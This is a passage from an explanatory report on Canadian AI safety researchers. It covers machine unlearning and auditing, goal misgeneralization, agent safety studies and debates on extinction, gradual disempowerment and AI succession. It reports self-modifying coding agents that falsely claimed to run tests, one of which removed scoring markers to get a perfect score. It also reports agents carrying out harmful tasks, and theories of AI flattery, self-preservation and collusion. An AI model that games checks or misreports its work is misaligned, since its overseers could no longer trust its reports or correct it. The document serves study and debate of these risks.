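| General photographs (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

Accuracy falls because each model learns from a twentieth of the data, which has little effect on easy tasks but a large effect on hard ones. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNet to about two points, but the deletion scheme then doesn't cover the data used to train that starting model.

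Later work mostly alters a finished model, because companies don't build large language models as 20 small ones that vote. Grosse's University of Toronto page lists removing dangerous information among current research questions, and the two programs overlap here. Grosse, Papernot and Sheila McIlraith worked with McKinney, Thudi and others on *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), which reuses the inverse curvature matrix from influence functions. Its method, K-FADE, changes the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. It computes the curvature on data where the model's behaviour should stay the same, so it favours changes that have little effect elsewhere.

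They applied eight such steps to a model with seven billion weights. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biological weapons fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, where guessing would give 25%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. Two earlier methods suppressed the knowledge equally well but disturbed unrelated answers more. Side effects included gibberish replies to some texts about viruses or hacking. Further fine-tuning weakens the unlearning, though a developer can often restore much of it by adding the saved weight change again.

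K-FADE has no formal guarantee, and it is meant for developers who want to suppress certain outputs, not for people who want a record erased. *Machine Unlearning Doesn’t Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), which Papernot co-authored, warns policymakers against confusing these aims. A model can still infer an answer from related material after every document on the subject has been removed, and its weights can still contain a text that it refuses to produce.

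### Can anyone check that a model has forgotten?

A person who asks a company to delete their data from a model usually has to trust that the company did it. In 2021, Anvith Thudi, Hengrui Jia, Ilia Shumailov and Papernot showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training on different datasets can lead to the same weights. A company could therefore leave its model unchanged and present a plausible training history that omits the record it was asked to delete, and examining the weights wouldn't reveal the deception.

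Papernot's group responded by checking the procedure. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022, revised 2025), Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues describe a scheme in which the company gives a cryptographic proof that it carried out the unlearning step correctly and that the record is absent from the new training set. They got it to work for linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks. The proof shows that the company followed an agreed procedure, but not that the procedure removes the record's influence.

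Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test that directly in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. Their auditor repeatedly trains a model on data that includes a random half of a set of candidate batches, has the algorithm unlearn that half, and guesses from the resulting model which batches were included. If the unlearning worked, the guesses should be little better than chance. The score is a lower bound on ε, where e^ε is the largest factor by which the probability of any result can differ between the unlearned model and a suitable model that never saw the data. An ε of 0.1 allows a difference of about 11%, while an ε of 50 allows a factor of more than 10²¹, which is effectively no protection.

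The bounds were very small for algorithms with a mathematical guarantee but often exceeded 50 to 60 for methods without one, including some based on curvature. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used a standard image dataset and text by Shakespeare, so the size of the gap may differ for large language models. Their auditor also has access that a regulator might get but a member of the public won't: the initial weights, the order of the data and the ability to rerun training at will.

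*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (November 2026) goes furthest on this point, arguing that even a company that honestly retrains from scratch can't demonstrate this to an outsider unless it designed the system to produce evidence. Seven years after the sharding paper, deletion is possible but involves trade-offs, and proving it to the person concerned is still mostly a research problem.

Papernot's best-known work outside privacy is on models trained on other models' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Papernot and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a copy on the first model's output, and repeated this for several generations. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about 34 after training on the real text and then rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval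 church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping a tenth of the original data in each round prevented most of the damage. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse didn't occur if synthetic text was added to the real data instead of replacing it. Adding synthetic text is closer to how developers work, so the first paper is better read as a warning against discarding human text than as a forecast that models will collapse.

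### Agents that pursue the wrong thing

Krueger's best-known experiment demonstrates goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch, Krueger and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of a simple video game. The agents were rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents typically ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Moving the coin in even a few percent of the training levels made this mistake much rarer.

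In a second game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected keys they had no use for.

Since this 2022 work, Krueger has studied a remedy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek, Krueger and colleagues chose training levels in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. This finds the rare levels where pursuing the wrong goal lowers the score. The method made agents in grid worlds more robust, though not in every case. It also depends on a level generator that can produce such levels, which is easy when the goal is reaching a coin and much harder when it is something like honesty.

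Jeff Clune experiments with agents that change their own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Clune and colleagues started with one coding agent. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, had it rewrite its own tools and working methods, tested the new version on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it still worked. The underlying language model never changed. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20%. On a second benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

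One run is more relevant to safety than either score. Some agents had claimed to run tests that they never ran. The researchers added a check that used special markers in the agents' logs to detect these false claims, and made the result the score to improve. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, against explicit instructions, without fixing the problem. This is reward hacking by a system that could edit part of the code used to score it. The researchers caught it by reading a record of every code change, which gets harder as the changes grow longer and more numerous.

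Siva Reddy's group has studied agents that comply with harmful requests. For *SafeArena* (2025), Ada Tur, Nicholas Meade, Reddy and colleagues wrote 250 harmful tasks and 250 harmless counterparts for agents operating copies of four websites, including a forum and an online shop. The harmful tasks covered misinformation, harassment, illegal activity, cybercrime and social bias. An agent using GPT-4o completed 34.7% of them, and one using the open model Qwen-2-VL completed 27.3%. Some of the other attempts failed because the agent couldn't do the task, not because it refused, so a more capable agent that refused equally often would do more harm. Results on the harmless tasks help to distinguish inability from refusal. Both models are now well out of date, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

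A group of agents can also fail when no one has asked for anything harmful. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues had five language-model agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents caught fish and then talked, and the remaining stock doubled, up to the limit of 100. They could each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but taking 12 each would empty the lake in the third month. Of the 15 models tested, all but the most powerful exhausted the resource, and even the best sustained it for a full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

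In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues had models play a game in which each player can contribute to a common fund or keep the money and still benefit from what others give. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series were markedly worse at cooperating than some ordinary models. This isn't necessarily a defect of reasoning, since acting in one's own interest is a defensible answer to such a game, but developers can't assume that cooperation will improve along with test scores.

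### Fairness, faulty software and scaling

Golnoosh Farnadi studies whether models treat groups of people equally. In *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024), Prakhar Ganesh, Farnadi and colleagues compared techniques for reducing bias and found that most performed about equally well once each was properly tuned. A published ranking may therefore depend more on the test settings than on the techniques.

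Foutse Khomh studies faults in the software used to build AI models. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Florian Tambon, Khomh and colleagues reviewed 1,168 reported problems with Keras and TensorFlow, two widely used toolkits, and identified 77 reproducible bugs that gave wrong results without a crash or error message. Such bugs matter for every experiment described here because a faulty toolkit can produce a convincing but false result. Khomh's group later studied mistakes in code written by language models.

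Irina Rish studies how performance changes as models grow. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ethan Caballero, Kshitij Gupta, Rish and Krueger fitted curves made of several power-law segments with smooth bends between them. The curves predicted larger models' results better than a single power law did, including in cases where performance gets worse before it improves. But they can't predict a bend if all the measurements come from well before it.

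That limit applies to most of these experiments. Grosse's patterns of influence looked like word matching in a model with 810 million weights and like shared themes in one with 52 billion, and nobody could have inferred the larger model's pattern from the smaller one's. A failure in a small agent shows that the failure is possible, and sometimes what causes it, but not how often a more capable agent will fail. Good results are even harder to extrapolate. The agent in the coin game did not recognise that it was being tested, but a system that can recognise a test could behave well only during the test, so a low failure rate would be little evidence of how it behaves in use.

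## Arguments and public statements on catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI seriously harms a whole society or humanity, including by causing extinction or permanent loss of human control. Tests on current models can't determine how large this risk is. Chair holders' public views differ. Krueger thinks extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. Richard Sutton expects AI to succeed humanity and thinks people should welcome this.

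### Bengio on loss of control

Bengio set aside warnings about catastrophic risk for years. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter of October 8, Bengio admits to having minimised colleagues' arguments and blames "motivated reasoning", the wish to continue work that Bengio loved. Any catastrophic risks seemed remote, and Bengio assumed that someone would fix them in time. Bengio stopped dismissing the warnings after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which showed Bengio that the field was much closer than expected to powerful systems that nobody knows how to control. The following May, Fortune (2023) described Bengio as the first signatory of a letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development.

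The letter explains why Bengio was slow to worry. He makes the argument for worrying in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on September 11, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Bengio attributes such behaviour to how developers train models, first to imitate people and then to earn rewards.

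AI systems learn to flatter when training rewards answers that human raters like, since raters often prefer agreeable text to true text. Self-preservation can arise without being rewarded directly, because a system that stays in operation and gains control over its surroundings is better placed to achieve almost any goal. The human writing it imitates is also full of self-preservation and the pursuit of control. Collusion helps agents whenever their goals overlap. A larger model with more training is better at finding actions that serve its goals, so Bengio expects the misbehaviour to become more severe unless developers change how they train their models.

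Bengio calls these explanations hypotheses. They fit the incidents but came after them, and careless containment would explain some of the same facts. LawZero's planned comparison with ordinary models would test them better.

In an AFP interview that month, published in The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio described AI systems that win people's trust and persuade them to act against the common interest. He said later systems might not need people to act in the physical world. He called the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and said that shutting down a banking system would also be very serious.

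Bengio's demands are mainly political, and include treaties and institutions like those for nuclear weapons, with democratic safeguards. In October Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that a technical fix wouldn't be enough on its own, because even a safe method could serve as "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands.

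### Whether to leave the companies

Bengio addressed the October letter to researchers at frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable models. He concedes that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China does, and each company's belief that it alone would deploy such a system morally. The week before, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given the UN Security Council warnings similar to Bengio's. Bengio criticizes them for saying they have a choice but not acting as if they do.

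The letter also invites readers to work on safer AI at places like LawZero, which had received C$300 million from Canada and Germany three weeks earlier. One drawback is that the companies might carry on with fewer careful people inside. Bengio's argument depends heavily on whether departures would slow the companies down, which is an empirical question.

Grosse works on the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, one of these companies. On a University of Toronto web page, Grosse writes that alignment is the most important problem to work on now because AI is progressing so quickly. Grosse also asks how anyone could assure the safety of systems capable of strategic deception, and how to get reliable information from models that people don't fully trust. These reasons explain Grosse's choice of subject but not of employer, so they can't be read as an answer to Bengio. Grosse's study of a 52-billion-parameter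 model does show what researchers can do with access to a company's models.

Clune's position is less clear. In the 2019 paper *AI-GAs*, Clune urged researchers to work more on algorithms that produce general AI by themselves, and discussed the safety problems specific to that approach. In 2024 Clune and Bengio were co-authors of a paper in *Science* on extreme risks from AI. Clune then co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to build self-improving AI, while Bengio's letter describes the industry's pace toward the same goal as "relentless". Someone could consistently believe that the technology is dangerous and that cautious people should be the ones to build it, but attributing that reasoning to Clune would be a guess.

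### Krueger and Evitable

Krueger began worrying about extinction much earlier than Bengio did. Krueger told a House of Commons committee on February 2, 2026 about going to Montréal to study under Bengio, hoping the experts had good reasons not to be concerned, and finding that hardly anyone was thinking about the problem (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). Krueger said researchers feared for years that raising it would hurt their careers.

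In the testimony, Krueger argues that companies are trying to build superintelligent AI (AI much more capable than people at everything) without any reliable way to control it. Tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. Strictly speaking, this is also true of bridges, but engineers understand why a bridge stands up, whereas developers grow neural networks by training and don't understand the result. Developers instead try to give systems the right goals, but they can do this only approximately. Krueger thinks even a small error could lead a superintelligent system to take the resources that people need to survive. He expected superintelligent systems in about five years without intervention.

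Krueger and Bengio differ most on whether research can solve the control problem. Krueger told the committee not to expect any amount of investment to solve it in the foreseeable future. Bengio wrote in his October letter that he was more confident than ever in a path to AI that stays under human control. If Krueger is right, Scientist AI does not justify letting AI development continue.

Krueger founded the nonprofit Evitable to inform and organise the public against the race to superintelligence. In its launch post, *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger argues that the risk of disaster is large and not worth taking if any tolerable alternative exists, and proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Few companies can make these chips, so governments could verify a ban. Krueger compares the ban with limits on nuclear weapons, which have slowed their spread without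 stopping it. One commenter replied that restrictions would do more harm than good if they held back the weaker competitors first and left the strongest free to race. That objection would apply to an agreement that covered only some countries.

The demands have since become more urgent. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview with Henri Mattila, Krueger called extinction "more likely than not" without a change of course. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk supported it. Krueger welcomed this. But in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Krueger said the plans didn't go far or fast enough and asked for an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, Krueger supports Canadian lawmakers who want an international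 ban on superintelligence.

Evitable started with very little money. On its fundraising page, Manifund's *Evitable*, it was self-funded so far, and private donors had tentatively promised $40,000.

### Gradual disempowerment

Krueger also told the committee that even if companies keep control of superintelligent AI at first, it will replace people throughout society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that could end in catastrophe without any AI system trying to seize power. Krueger and Duvenaud are among its six authors. A shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared the same year at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

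The argument starts with two reasons institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation, which limits how badly they can treat people. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

Consumer spending is about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. People mostly have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, wages disappear, and so does most people's influence over what the economy produces. A firm that insists on human decision-makers loses business to one that doesn't. People might stay comfortable while their share of the economy shrank toward zero. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

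States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies with today's oil states, which depend less on their citizens and tend to give them less say. Norway is a counterexample, though it was a democracy before it found oil. Automated police and armies could also make protest ineffective, which would remove another check on the state.

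Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems wrote, distributed and consumed much of the culture, an ideology could keep spreading even while people fared badly.

Kulveit and colleagues argue against relying on these systems to correct each other. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their income just when the state had stopped depending on their taxes. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their profits on changing policy and public opinion. Losing influence in one area would thus make it harder to defend the others. The end point they describe is a permanent loss of human influence, which could include extinction if people could no longer command the resources they need to live. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible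 plan for preventing this.

### Would everyone lose power?

The most serious published objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that power would pass to a few people, not to machines. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people would stop earning wages, but argues that the income would go to the people who still owned the companies, chips and land. Even if AI systems earned wages, owners could make more copies until those wages fell to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The owners' spending would keep culture within limits they could accept.

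Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would also lose power. If alignment works, they will have truthful, superhuman advisers to warn them, and they are few enough to strike a deal. Davidson thinks everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power, or as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Davidson adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

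Kulveit complains in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that readers follow the economic argument but then avoid its implications for states and culture by turning to details, such as whether machines will ever outcompete people at massage. Davidson, however, addresses the economy, states and culture in turn.

Duvenaud answered the point about good advice in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Duvenaud agrees that aligned advisers are the best reason for hope, but expects them to fall short because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. Governments might also keep the fully obedient systems for themselves and allow the public only restricted ones, since no government wants its citizens to have expert help in organising against it. Duvenaud thinks a slow loss of influence would probably end in something faster, such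 as a coup. This is close to Davidson's view, and the two disagree mostly about whether those at the top would be safe.

Owners' wealth would protect them only if somebody enforced their property rights. Duvenaud later discusses how those rights could erode in Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, along with why alignment might become unpopular, forecasting, and governance. Davidson's argument is stronger for the near future, when states and owners still need each other, than for the distant future. The difference is small for everybody else, because they lose their influence either way.

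In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the likelier result is conflict and sudden changes of direction, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. There is already some resistance, such as the march against new data centres in Vancouver in June 2026. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered "not necessarily". Jedlička's point weakens the claim that the slide would be smooth, but a violent struggle over AI wouldn't necessarily leave people in control.

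### The case against extinction fears

Blake Richards of McGill made the best-known sceptical case among the chair holders in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in *Noema* magazine. He wrote it with Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of Université de Montréal, who also hold chairs, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. Species drive others extinct by, for example, competing with them for resources or hunting them. The four argued that AI doesn't fit this pattern because it depends on people to mine materials for, build and repair the huge industrial system that supplies its chips and electricity. In their view, an AI that wiped out humanity would therefore soon destroy itself.

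They also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from current or near-term harms, such as disinformation and job losses. It can also suit the large AI companies, which would rather discuss a distant catastrophe than their present conduct.

The argument from dependence holds only as long as the dependence lasts. Bengio's remark that AI might one day manage without people in the physical world directly contradicts its main premise, and which view is right depends largely on progress in robotics. Despite their different conclusions, the essay and *Gradual Disempowerment* both concern AI's need for people. Richards and colleagues infer safety from that need, while Kulveit and colleagues examine what happens when it ends. The essay is about extinction, so it doesn't rule out a society that keeps people alive but gives them no say.

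Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar don't seem to have published a revision. They wrote before the agent incidents of 2026, so one or more of them might make the case differently now.

The worry about distraction hasn't obviously come true in Canadian research funding. Papernot and Régis planned to start the CAISI Research Program with present and emerging harms, and long-term risks stayed in its mandate. This choice of priorities doesn't show how likely either of them thinks extinction is.

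### Sutton on succession

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, accepts that AI will probably end up in charge and disagrees that this is bad. In *AI Succession*, a talk recorded for a Shanghai conference in 2023, Sutton urged people to prepare for the change but not to fear it. Sutton gave the argument in four steps to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity and can decide how the world should be run.
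2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession by AI, or by people enhanced by AI, is inevitable. He welcomes it because people can take pride in such minds as their offspring, and because the transition from life that copies itself to designed beings would be a great step in the history of the universe.

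Patel replied that the kind of change matters, since a revolution can go well or terribly, and Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good. But the four steps are about who gains power, and give no reason to think that the winners would do anything worthwhile with it. Duvenaud fears just such an outcome, a civilisation that nobody wanted and that pursues "growth for growth's sake". Duvenaud also suggests that views favouring AI successors might spread because institutions run by machines could use them to dismiss people's claims as "speciesist".

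Krueger's chip proposal answers the first step. Stopping would take only an agreement among the few countries that control the supply of advanced chips, not a world government. They may well fail to reach one, but that failure would be political and wouldn't follow from anything about intelligence.

### Joint statements

Several chairholders have signed joint warnings. Krueger told the Commons committee that the 2023 extinction statement was Krueger's idea.

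| Date | Statement | Main demand | Signatories or authors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | Bengio |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Treat extinction risk as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Bengio, Krueger, Grosse, Hadfield |
| May 2024 | *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in *Science* | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety, and rules that tighten as capabilities grow | Bengio, Clune, McIlraith, Hadfield, Krueger |
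| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Bengio |
| October 2026 | Letter from 400 scientists | An international regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches | Bengio |

Krueger didn't yet hold a chair in 2023 or 2024. The wording of the 2025 demand is from BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. The demand is much stronger than the 2023 statement, which named a priority but included no call to stop, so signing the earlier text isn't evidence of support for a ban. People also decline to sign for many reasons, so a missing signature isn't evidence of disagreement.

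Siva Reddy, Golnoosh Farnadi and Foutse Khomh don't seem to have stated a clear public position on whether AI could cause human extinction. Their research on harmful agents, fairness and faulty software is compatible with any of the views described here.
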